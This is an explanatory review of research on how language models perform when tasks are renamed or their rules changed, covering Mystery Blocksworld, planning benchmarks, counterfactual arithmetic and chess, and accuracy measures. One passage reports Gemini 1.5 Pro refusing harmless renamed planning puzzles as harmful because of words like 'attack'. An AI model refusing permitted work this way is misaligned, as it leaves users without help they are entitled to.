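# Robustness of language models to small shifts in task rules

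## What counts as a small change to a task, and how its effect is measured

Language models, which are computer programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, can answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, often as well as human experts. Their accuracy can still fall when someone slightly alters a task they handle well, for instance by renaming its parts or reversing one rule. Researchers use such alterations to test what a model has learned. Its accuracy should fall little if it has learned a general method, but may fall a lot if it has learned only the usual form of the task.

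*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compares how language models perform on two versions of a task. The *default version* is the form that most examples in ordinary text follow, such as arithmetic in base ten. The *altered version* makes a small, deliberate change to the task's names, symbols, rules or details. It can already exist in writing, as addition in base nine does, as long as it is much less common than the default.

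### What a model learns from, and what lies outside it

Developers build a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in detail. In pre-training, they feed a large network of simple numerical units an immense quantity of text, cut into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, the weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Forms that are common in the text therefore shape the weights more than rare ones do. In post-training, which follows, developers use reinforcement learning, among other methods. The model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit automatic scoring because a program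 can often check whether an answer is right.

A *prompt* is the text that a user gives to a trained model, such as a question or instructions, perhaps with a few examples. Processing a prompt does not change the model's weights, so when a rule first appears in the prompt, the model has to follow it despite any conflicting tendencies it learned in training.

A *reasoning model* is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that didn't write out a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and interpreted each clue to fit. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. In principle, a chain of thought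 lets a model check a familiar answer against an unfamiliar rule, which is a good reason not to pool scores from the two types of system.

An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the examples in a model's training data. The term comes from a simpler setting, with one known set of training examples and one set of test examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, explain why it is hard to apply to today's models. Training has several stages, each with its own data, so a coding request in an odd format may be common in the pre-training data but unusual in the data later used to teach the model to follow instructions. Companies often keep the data secret. And "unlike" has to mean something like "less probable than some threshold", so somebody must choose the threshold.

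The result is a scale without a natural border. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, place statements on such a scale by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a value of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among twenty equally likely tokens. For a model with public training data, they confirmed that perplexity tracks how often a statement's word sequences occur in that data. The novelty of model-written text also lacks a natural border. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) treats novelty as a continuous spectrum, and *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) makes it depend on the body of text chosen for comparison. Clean borders exist mainly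 where researchers construct them, as in the toy experiments in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which use a small model trained only on stories free of typing errors, so that any typo is new to it.

### Five ways to alter tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough to illustrate every kind of change that matters here. Two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, one with Xs and the other with Os, and the first to complete a row, column or diagonal wins. If both play well, the game is a draw. In the position below, the numbers stand for empty squares, and the first player, who plays X, is to move.

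```
X X 3
O O 6
7 8 9
```

The correct move is square 3, which completes the top row.

A *renaming* replaces the names in a task with other words or strings and leaves every rule unchanged. If the marks are called "florps" and "dravs" and the grid a "tarn", square 3 still wins. A task can also be disguised by changing more than its names. Suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe, because if the numbers are arranged in a magic square (with rows 2, 7, 6; 9, 5, 1; and 4, 3, 8), three of them add up to 15 exactly when they lie in a line. In the position above, the first player holds 2 and 7, the opponent holds 9 and 5, and the winning pick is 6, which is in the place of square 3. The number game keeps the *structure* of tic-tac-toe, meaning the relations and permitted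 moves that determine the correct answers whatever the parts are called. It may be harder, though, because players have to add numbers instead of looking for lines.

The choice of new names matters too. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), one set of renamed games uses random strings and another uses dictionary words, whose everyday meanings can conflict with the rules. A conflicting name, such as "a defeat" for a completed line, brings the change closer to the next kind.

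In a *meaning swap*, familiar symbols exchange their functions, as when "+" means subtract. If the first player owns the Os and the opponent owns the Xs, the winning move on the same printed board is now square 6. The underlying game has not changed, so a solver could swap the letters and solve the ordinary puzzle. Wu and colleagues distinguish superficial changes, which allow such a shortcut back to the default version, from changes that affect how the task works throughout. A model that takes the shortcut may score well on the altered version while still relying on what it has memorized about the default one.

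A *changed rule* has a deeper effect. If making three in a row loses the game instead of winning it, square 3 now loses immediately. Square 6 also loses a few moves later if the opponent plays well, while any square in the bottom row keeps the draw. The reversal also upsets general advice about the game. *Move first, and become unbeatable* (Pan, 2022) shows that the first player in the reversed game can guarantee a draw only by opening in the centre and then answering each move on the square directly opposite. This seems wrong at first, because the centre lies on more lines than any other square and players want to avoid lines.

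The rules can also stay the same while one detail of a familiar problem changes. Suppose the question is whether Ann can force a win at noughts and crosses after she opens in the centre and Ben replies on the middle of an edge. The answer is yes. If Ben replies in a corner instead, he can hold the draw, so the answer becomes no, although the problem reads almost the same. A solver who recognises the problem and stops reading closely will miss the change.

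The last kind of change is a *wholly new rule system*. For example, players might add a mark each turn and then shift one row by a step, with the first to fill a two-by-two block winning. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a test of this kind, named after Martin Gardner, who wrote about variants of tic-tac-toe for the magazine. In the test, a system learns the rules of a game only when play begins. Because there is no default version from which to compute a drop in performance, the system has to be compared with something else, such as human players or a program that searches through all the moves.

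Of these changes, only renaming keeps the correct answer the same, apart from translating it into the new names. Statisticians make a related distinction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses *covariate shift* for a change in the inputs that leaves the rule linking input to answer the same, and *concept shift* for a change in the rule itself. Renaming and the altered story roughly fit the first term, and the reversed game roughly fits the second. The fit is loose because an altered version normally states its new rule in the prompt. If the prompt counts as part of the input, even the reversed game is just an unusual input with a definite answer, so it seems fair to hold a model to that answer.

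### Measuring the drop

The *drop* is accuracy on the default version minus accuracy on the altered version. The absolute drop is this difference in percentage points, so a model that goes from 90% to 72% has an absolute drop of 18 points. The relative drop is the difference divided by the default accuracy, which is 20% for this model. A weaker model that goes from 30% to 12% has the same absolute drop but a relative drop of 60%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the ratio of altered to default accuracy, which would be 0.8 and 0.4 for these two models. It caps the ratio at 1, so a model that improves under the alteration gets the same score as one whose accuracy doesn't change.

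Absolute and relative drops in accuracy should both be reported alongside the score expected from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a fall from 90% to 50% is a relative drop of only 44%, but it leaves the model doing no better than guessing. Sample size also matters. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error on a hundred questions is four percentage points, so a five-point drop could easily be due to chance.

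One attempt per question also hides something. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. Two measures deal with this, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains both. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k are right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

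pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@k is 1 − 0.1^4 = 0.9999, and pass^k is 0.9^4, or about 0.656. The model is almost certain to succeed at least once in four attempts, but about a third of the time it fails at least one of them.

Suppose an altered rule lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, a drop of 30 points on single attempts. Pass@4 falls by less than three points, to 0.974, while pass^4 falls by almost 53 points, to 0.130. Which figure matters depends on the use. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced pass^k, links pass@k with discovering solutions and pass^k with reliable service. However, discovering a solution through repeated attempts requires a *checker*, a program or procedure that reliably decides whether a proposed answer is correct, to identify the right attempt.

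The formulas apply only to individual tasks. If a model always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average success rate, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 0.9, because further attempts change nothing. An ingrained wrong answer can produce this pattern. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat consistency (whether repeated runs agree) separately from robustness (whether accuracy survives a change).

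In practice p is unknown, so testers estimate both measures from c successes in n attempts. The estimates are 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, nine successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass^4 of 126/210, or 0.6. For systems that act on files or databases, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the estimates assume earlier attempts leave nothing behind that could affect later ones.

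### What a fair test has to control

To test whether the model understood the new rule, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer differs between the two versions of the task. For addition in base nine, they ask which number comes after a given one. For reversed tic-tac-toe, one could show a finished row and ask who has won. A model that fails the check has still failed, but its low score on the main task is then weak evidence about its ability to play. Choosing the question takes judgement, since it may not be easy enough.

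The hardest factor to control is probably whether the two versions of a task are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist, and they give a musical example. Someone asked for the seventh note of a well-known tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. But a solver who knew the tune as a pattern of intervals would not need that step, so the extra difficulty is partly a sign of reliance on the default version.

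Renaming the parts of a task can accidentally change how the text splits into tokens. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) measured about 3.2 characters per token for English words and 1.9 for random strings of the same length, so a renamed task may be split into many more tokens. Shorter tokens don't always hurt performance, and they can make spelling tasks easier because they expose individual letters. Researchers can control for this directly by rerunning the renamed task with symbols that each form a single token, as in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025).

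*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) reports that people also lose some accuracy when a program's variables are given uninformative names, so a drop in accuracy alone does not distinguish models from people. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse on altered tasks under time pressure, but not necessarily with ample time, so a human baseline is hard to use if it omits the time allowed.

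### Recall, habit or difficulty

A model's score may drop on a changed task for three reasons. The model may have been recalling answers or fixed procedures, with no general method it could apply to the new version. It may have a general method but suffer interference from habit, like a driver who knows that traffic keeps left in a new country but still looks the wrong way. Or the changed task may be harder for anyone. Researchers need evidence to distinguish these explanations, though the first two can both be true of the same model. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum.

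A model's wrong answers can help show why it failed. In the reversed game above, square 3 is the default answer, and a model that picks it has followed either memory or habit. Square 6 is a different mistake, which a beginner with no habits could make by not looking far enough ahead. To separate memory from habit, one can give the model a reminder of the rule or more room to work. If it then finds the bottom row, it already had the method. If it keeps choosing square 3 while correctly stating that three in a row loses, memory becomes the more likely explanation, though a very strong habit would look much the same.

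## Experiments that rename a task's parts and keep its rules

Researchers used renaming to test ordinary software before they used it to test language models. A *planner* is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In 1998 the computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced tasks with disguised names into the International Planning Competition, to check that the competing planners worked from the stated rules alone. The disguise makes no difference to a planner, because it treats every name as an arbitrary label. Language models learn from text in which names nearly always mean something, and disguising the names at first had a very large effect on their performance.

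### Mystery Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time until they form a required stack. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and several older OpenAI models 600 such tasks, each with three to five blocks. They then renamed the actions and conditions in two ways and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. One version uses English words unrelated to blocks, and the other uses random strings of letters and digits. The table shows the action of picking up a block in all three versions, with most of the strings shortened.

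| | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up a block | attack an object | 1jpkithdyjmlikck an object |
| Must be true before | block is clear; block is on the table; hand is empty | province object; planet object; harmony | aqcj… object; 51nb… object; 3cov… |
| Becomes true after | hand holds the block | pain object | gk5a… object |

A block is clear when nothing lies on top of it. In every version, the three starting conditions stop being true once the action is complete.

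The prompt states all of these rules, so the renamed versions still contain everything a solver strictly needs. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 tasks with the original names, but only 1 with the misleading words and 0 with the random strings. Adding a worked example to the prompt made little difference, with 206, 26 and 12 tasks solved, respectively.

In one task, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. With ordinary names, GPT-4 produced a valid plan that was two steps longer than necessary. Another version used misleading words to describe the same arrangement as "object a craves object b" and "object d craves object c", and the goal was for c to crave a. GPT-4's third step in this version was to attack object d. In the original terms, this means picking up the yellow block from the table while it is still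 on the orange one, which the rules forbid.

Feedback helped far more with ordinary names than with the new ones. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 tasks of each kind that GPT-4 had failed, gave it feedback from a program that pinpoints errors in plans, and let it try again up to 15 times. It solved 41 of the ordinary tasks but only 5 of those with misleading words. Its failed plans for the renamed tasks seem to have contained little worth repairing. A conventional planner that works by correcting a draft needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans for ordinary tasks, 15.8 when it started from an empty plan, and 16.1 when it started from GPT-4's plans for the renamed tasks.

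In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati) repeated the test and found that models without reasoning training had improved on the ordinary tasks but hardly at all on the renamed ones. The best of these models, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary tasks, but none of them solved even 5% of the tasks renamed with misleading words. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed tasks on the grounds that a reply would be harmful, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

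The same researchers also gave GPT-4 a key that translated each misleading word back into its Blocksworld term. If GPT-4 had a working method and failed to see that it applied, the key should have brought its score close to the roughly 35% it achieved on ordinary Blocksworld. Its score with the key was 10%. Translating and planning at once may have been too much for a model that did not write out its working at length, but the result makes it hard to attribute the low scores to the unfamiliar words alone.

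OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. The researchers used new random strings because they worried that the published misleading words had entered the model's training data. They also used a more formal prompt with the random strings, so the type of name, earlier exposure and the prompt could each help explain the gap between 52.8% and 37.3%. Average solving time rose from 40 seconds on the ordinary tasks to 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings.

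In that study, increasing the number of steps hurt accuracy more than renaming did. The model o1-preview solved only 23.6% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 steps.

### New planning tasks for newer models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test for models released up to early 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, which are families of tasks that share the same rules. The domains include Blocksworld, directing an elevator, making sandwiches for children with allergies, delivering packages, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. The domains are well known, but the models were unlikely to have already seen solutions to the new tasks.

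Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no outside tools. A program called VAL then executed the plan step by step and accepted it only if every action was legal and the goal was met at the end. For the altered version, the researchers replaced the name of every action, condition and object with a random string. The study first appeared in November 2025, and the researchers later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

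| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 13% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100% |

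GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the comparison, solved no tasks under either set of names. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of three conventional planners, solved 234 under each. Renaming moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from slightly above Scorpion Maidu to slightly below it.

The drop has shrunk quickly, but it doesn't depend only on how capable a model is. GPT-5 solved many more ordinary tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its score fell by more than twice as large a percentage when the parts were renamed. The absolute drop can also be misleading on its own. GPT-4.1's was similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though GPT-4.1's score fell to zero.

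Because each model had only one attempt per task, the smaller differences are uncertain. With the random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 30 to 34 on package delivery, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 31 to 41 on a domain about collecting spanners. A second run could plausibly change Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 tasks by several in either direction, but not DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the model was using extra computation to compensate for the missing cues. A statement such as "the truck is in Paris" is easy to keep track of, but when its terms are renamed, the model may have to check the rules again to find out what kind of fact it is. Part of the increase may also come from tokenization. Larni and colleagues found that random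 strings split into more tokens than English words of the same length, so restating a renamed situation takes more tokens. The model's scores on renamed tasks might therefore drop under a lower limit, and some of its remaining failures may have come from reaching this one.

#### Recognising a task through its disguise

A renamed puzzle keeps its structure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognized the original puzzle. In its written reasoning, it consistently named the original domain for Blocksworld, Sokoban, package delivery and a floor-painting task, but never for the other four domains. One could therefore object that its good results on renamed tasks come from remembering strategies for the domains it recognized.

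By Corrêa and colleagues' figures, the model went from 141 solved tasks to 134 on the domains it did not recognise, and from 104 to 97 on the ones it did. It lost seven tasks in each group, so recognising a domain gave no visible protection.

This is fairly strong evidence against the objection. However, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, point out that Google's public interface shows only a summary of what a Gemini model writes while thinking. A model may also use a familiar strategy without naming the puzzle it comes from. So even if the word "elevator" doesn't appear in a summary, the model may still have used something it learned about elevators.

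Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly. They described it to Gemini 3 Pro as a puzzle about a graph, a set of points joined by links. Blocks became points, the table became a fixed root, and the hand became a temporary holding point with space for one link. The model had to detach and reattach points until the required links existed. The permitted moves exactly match those of Blocksworld, but nothing in the description suggests towers or gravity.

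In one series of tasks, the researchers steadily increased the number of blocks that had to end up in the final stack. With the ordinary description, Gemini 3 Pro still solved tasks with more than 100 blocks. With the graph description, it began to fail occasionally at around 90 and failed consistently after 150. In another series, the researchers increased the size and number of the towers along with the size of the final stack. The model began making errors on smaller tasks in the graph version, but it also solved some graph tasks more than twice as large as the largest Blocksworld tasks it solved. The new description seems to have made the model less reliable without reducing the maximum task size it could solve.

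### Words, placeholders and random strings

The size of the drop depends on the new names chosen. The clearest comparison comes from *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, which covers 35 games written in a formal rule language. In the main renaming test, a model receives the rules and a sequence of five moves, and must list every fact about the resulting position. The exact-state score is the share of sequences for which the list has no missing or extra facts.

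The researchers renamed the parts of each game in three ways. The word "cell", for instance, became a numbered placeholder ("term12"), a compound of dictionary words ("openvessel") or a random string ("AoinIj6"). Exact-state scores for the four models were as follows.

| Model | Ordinary names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.734 | 0.583 | 0.523 | 0.643 |
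| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.591 | 0.427 | 0.313 | 0.411 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.389 | 0.083 | 0.014 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.133 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.059 |

Dictionary words hurt every model's performance the most, which the researchers attributed to the conflict between the words' everyday meanings and the rules. For example, "opponent" became "calmcompass", which suggests tranquillity and direction rather than a rival player. Random strings have no such associations and placeholders have few, but placeholders like "term12" and "term13" look so similar that a model may mix them up. This could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with placeholders than with random strings, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B scored about the same with both.

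The order was reversed in Mystery Blocksworld, where o1-preview did better with misleading words than with random strings. That comparison is less trustworthy than the one between the games, because the prompt also changed and the misleading words may have leaked into training data. GPT-4, given one worked example, also did better with the misleading words, scoring 26 out of 600 against 12. The prompt problem doesn't affect those scores, but both are close to zero. The game results are the better guide for models that can do the task at all.

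The size of the drop also depends on how strict the scoring is. A second score gives partial credit by dividing the number of facts that appear in both the model's list and the correct one by the number that appear in either. By this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.898 with random strings and 0.865 with ordinary names, so renaming appears to have helped, although the model got fewer complete positions right with random strings. An answer in an unreadable format gets zero under both measures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly misplaced brackets in one of the games with ordinary names, which may have lowered its average there.

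Longer sequences widened the gap. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exact-state score with placeholders was 0.089 below the ordinary score after one move and 0.181 below it after ten. Some widening is expected because an early mistake usually makes every later position wrong. If the model got each move right 95% of the time with ordinary names and 86% of the time with placeholders, and the errors were independent, the gap would reach about 0.38 by the tenth move (0.95^10 is 0.60 and 0.86^10 is 0.22). The measured gap grew more slowly, probably because the errors cluster in certain games. After five moves, switching from ordinary names to placeholders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.80 to 0.15 on the game platformJumpers but raised it from 0.65 to 0.90 on checkers.

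Ordinary names can also mislead models. The rules of a trading game called "farmers" omit the rule that a player who buys one commodity loses the one held before. Both Gemini models applied this missing rule anyway, presumably because it makes sense for a game about trade. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked directly whether the rules contained mistakes, but it followed common sense when it had to work out positions.

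### A larger drop in an older model

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names of actions and conditions with meaningless tokens. The model solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of the tasks, respectively. It attempted a plan every time, so the decline came entirely from plans with illegal or malformed actions.

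One strength of the design is that every level uses the same 40 tasks with the same shortest solutions, so only the vocabulary differs. But 40 tasks are too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 80% for ordinary names and 26% to 55% for full renaming. The overall decline is probably real, but the small rise at the end is not meaningful.

These results are reasonably consistent with Corrêa and colleagues' findings, given the model tested. Debnath and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 without special training in long reasoning, and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up to 65,536 tokens for reasoning alone. Qwen's relative drop was 41%, the same as DeepSeek-R1's in the larger study. Across the two sets of results, older or weaker models lose a large part of their ability when the names change, while the strongest lose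 little. Debnath and colleagues describe language models in general as unreliable planners, but the evidence they cite dates from 2023, and they explicitly make no claim about the leading commercial models.

Their other results are a further reason for caution. On separately generated sets of tasks, the same Qwen model solved 30% of the ordinary tasks and 35% of the renamed ones, so the drop disappeared. A smaller Qwen model with 14 billion weights fell from 40% to zero, and Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 40% to 27.5%. The researchers could not explain why the largest model did worse than two smaller models on the ordinary tasks but better than every smaller model on the renamed ones. Each figure is based on 40 tasks, and because the two sets contain different tasks, one may have been harder than the other. The gradual experiment avoids that problem, so it deserves more weight.

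### Themes, numbers and formatting

All the experiments so far take meaningful names away. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) instead add them to 474 small games, each at five levels of difficulty. In these games the model has to ask questions to discover something hidden. A very simple one hides a number from 1 to 4, and the model may ask whether it is odd or greater than 2 before it answers. The original games are abstract, and the altered versions add a theme from education, healthcare, transport, manufacturing or law without changing the solution. For example, the points of a graph might become patients who have been in contact with one another.

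Most models did slightly worse when the task had a theme. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.0 percentage points at the easiest level and 6.5 at the hardest. Averaged over the five levels, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 7 points, Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.4 lost about 2 each, and Qwen3-max lost almost nothing. Both Gemini models did worse at every level, so their drops are unlikely to be due to chance, whereas GPT-5.4 did better at one level and worse at the others.

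Meaningful names alone therefore do not help. "Pick up" and "on the table" help in Blocksworld because their usual meanings match the rules, and probably also because the models' training data contains a lot about that task. A theme added to an abstract game has no such match. A theme about patients, for example, suggests symptoms, ages and doctors, none of which matter to the puzzle. The extra length may also lower scores. When Fan and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into the rules and replies without adding a theme, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.9 points and GPT-5.4 lost 6.3.

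An earlier study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 word problems from a popular school mathematics test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A problem about Mia's four boxes of six pencils might become one about Omar's seven boxes of nine. Changing only the names usually had a small effect on accuracy, and changing the numbers had a larger one. Most models also did better on the original 100 problems than on a typical set of new versions, which suggests that some of the originals, or close copies, were in their training data.

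Only the first of these two changes is a renaming as defined here. Changing the numbers changes the answer and can make the arithmetic harder, so a drop in accuracy may reflect added difficulty as well as memorization. The results also come from 2024 models, most of them small open models without reasoning training.

Changing a prompt's formatting is even more superficial, since it leaves the names alone. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a label and its text. For LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, accuracy on the same task differed by as much as 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats, though typical differences were much smaller.

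The planning experiments show similar effects. GPT-4 solved 210 Blocksworld tasks when the prompt described them in English and 106 when it used PDDL. Adding a worked example to the prompt lowered LLaMA 3.1 405B's score from 62.6% to 47.3%. Differences this large mean a renaming experiment has to keep everything else in the prompt fixed. They also suggest that part of the drop on renamed tasks had little to do with the names, because almost any unusual presentation could lower scores for models of that generation.

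### What a renaming test leaves open

When a model's score barely changes after random strings replace the familiar words, the score cannot have depended much on those words. This rules out the simplest kind of memorization, in which a model continues a well-known text in the usual way, but the model may still be relying on memory of the task's structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, could tell that a renamed Sokoban puzzle was Sokoban, and any strategy it had learned for pushing boxes would still have applied. Testing whether a model can cope without such strategies requires rules it has not seen before.

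A large drop can also have more than one explanation, because meaningful names carry useful information. The rules of Blocksworld imply but never state that a block cannot be in two places at once. Readers know this immediately from the phrases "on the table" and "on top of the blue block", but in Mystery Blocksworld they have to work out that "planet" and "craves" exclude each other. A model that fails without this help may still have a general method that needs more time. This explanation fits the fact that o1-preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked longer on renamed tasks, but it fits GPT-4's failure with the translation key less well. Measuring accuracy at several reasoning limits would help to distinguish a slow but sound method from the lack of a general method, since accuracy should recover with a higher limit if the method is sound.

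Random strings are in one respect an easy test, because they remove helpful associations without adding misleading ones. The dictionary words in the game experiment come closer to conflicting with what a model has learned, and they reduced performance more. A meaning swap, such as making "+" subtract, directly contradicts what the model has learned, so a model whose performance barely changes with random names could still fail when meanings are swapped.

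## Experiments that change the rules or swap the meanings of familiar symbols

Experiments that contradict what a model has learned, by changing a rule or swapping two familiar symbols, have produced some of the largest performance drops in the literature. The newest models, however, have achieved a few nearly perfect scores in these experiments.

### Eleven tasks with one changed condition

The usual design goes back to Wu and colleagues, who in 2023 changed one condition in each of 11 tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, which has no digit 9. In base nine a column carries at nine, so 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 to carry, and 2 + 6 + 1 gives another 0 with 1 to carry. (In base ten the two numbers are 25 and 56, which add up to 81, or nine nines.) The procedure is the one children learn at school, except for the number at which they carry.

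The 11 tasks cover arithmetic, running and writing Python programs, grammar, logic, compass directions, drawing, guitar and ukulele chords, melodies, chess, and the card game SET. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of them when prompted to think step by step. The last column shows its accuracy on the comprehension check for the altered version.

| Task | Change | Default | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
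| Two-digit addition | Base nine instead of ten | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Running a Python program | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set of three cards in SET | Exactly two of the cards must show the same number | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
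| Placing objects on a map | East and west swap | 98.0% | 23.0% | 100% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The starkest result is in chess, where the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. The popular first move of a knight to f3 became illegal, because the knights now start on c1 and f1 and neither can reach f3 in one move. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 53.6%, with a standard error of 2.5 points, which isn't clearly better than guessing. Yet it identified the new starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly every time, so it had evidently processed the change.

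GPT-4 was more accurate at arithmetic in bases eight (60.2%) and sixteen (74.0%) than in bases nine (38.6%) and eleven (56.5%), although nine and eleven are closer to ten. Programmers use bases eight and sixteen, so text about them is much more common. The gap between bases ten and sixteen also widened with longer numbers. Going from two digits to four lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten, but from 74.0% to 9.1% in base sixteen. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization, since extra steps should reduce accuracy less when a model has memorized many of the answers.

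Worked examples in the prompt helped a great deal. GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose to 48.1% with one example, 79.7% with four, and 88.4% with sixteen. In base eight, one example was enough for 97.3%. In base eleven, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 25.7% with one example, then rose to 86.9% with sixteen. (Bases eleven and sixteen need letters as extra digits, which may be why one example was confusing.) Sixteen sums can hardly teach addition from nothing, so GPT-4 must have already had most of a general method but failed to use it reliably. Pure recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for its arithmetic. However, the improvement was levelling off by sixteen examples, and accuracy in base nine was still more than eleven points below accuracy in base ten.

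Wu and colleagues caution that some of the drops they measured may be exaggerated, because the original and changed versions of a task may not be equally difficult. Other drops may be too small. People have written about other number bases and upside-down drawings online, so a change that was really new to the models might have hurt them more. The comprehension check for Python asks what a very short program prints, which already requires some of the skill under test. The researchers think it unlikely that a better prompt would close the gap, but concede that nobody can rule it out.

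They also found that models that scored higher on the default tasks usually scored higher on the altered ones, so ordinary test scores still helped predict how well a model would handle a change. In one exception, when the researchers rotated the compass by 180 degrees, GPT-4's accuracy at placing objects fell from 98% to 9%, while the accuracy of PaLM-2, a weaker Google model, rose from 84% to 91%.

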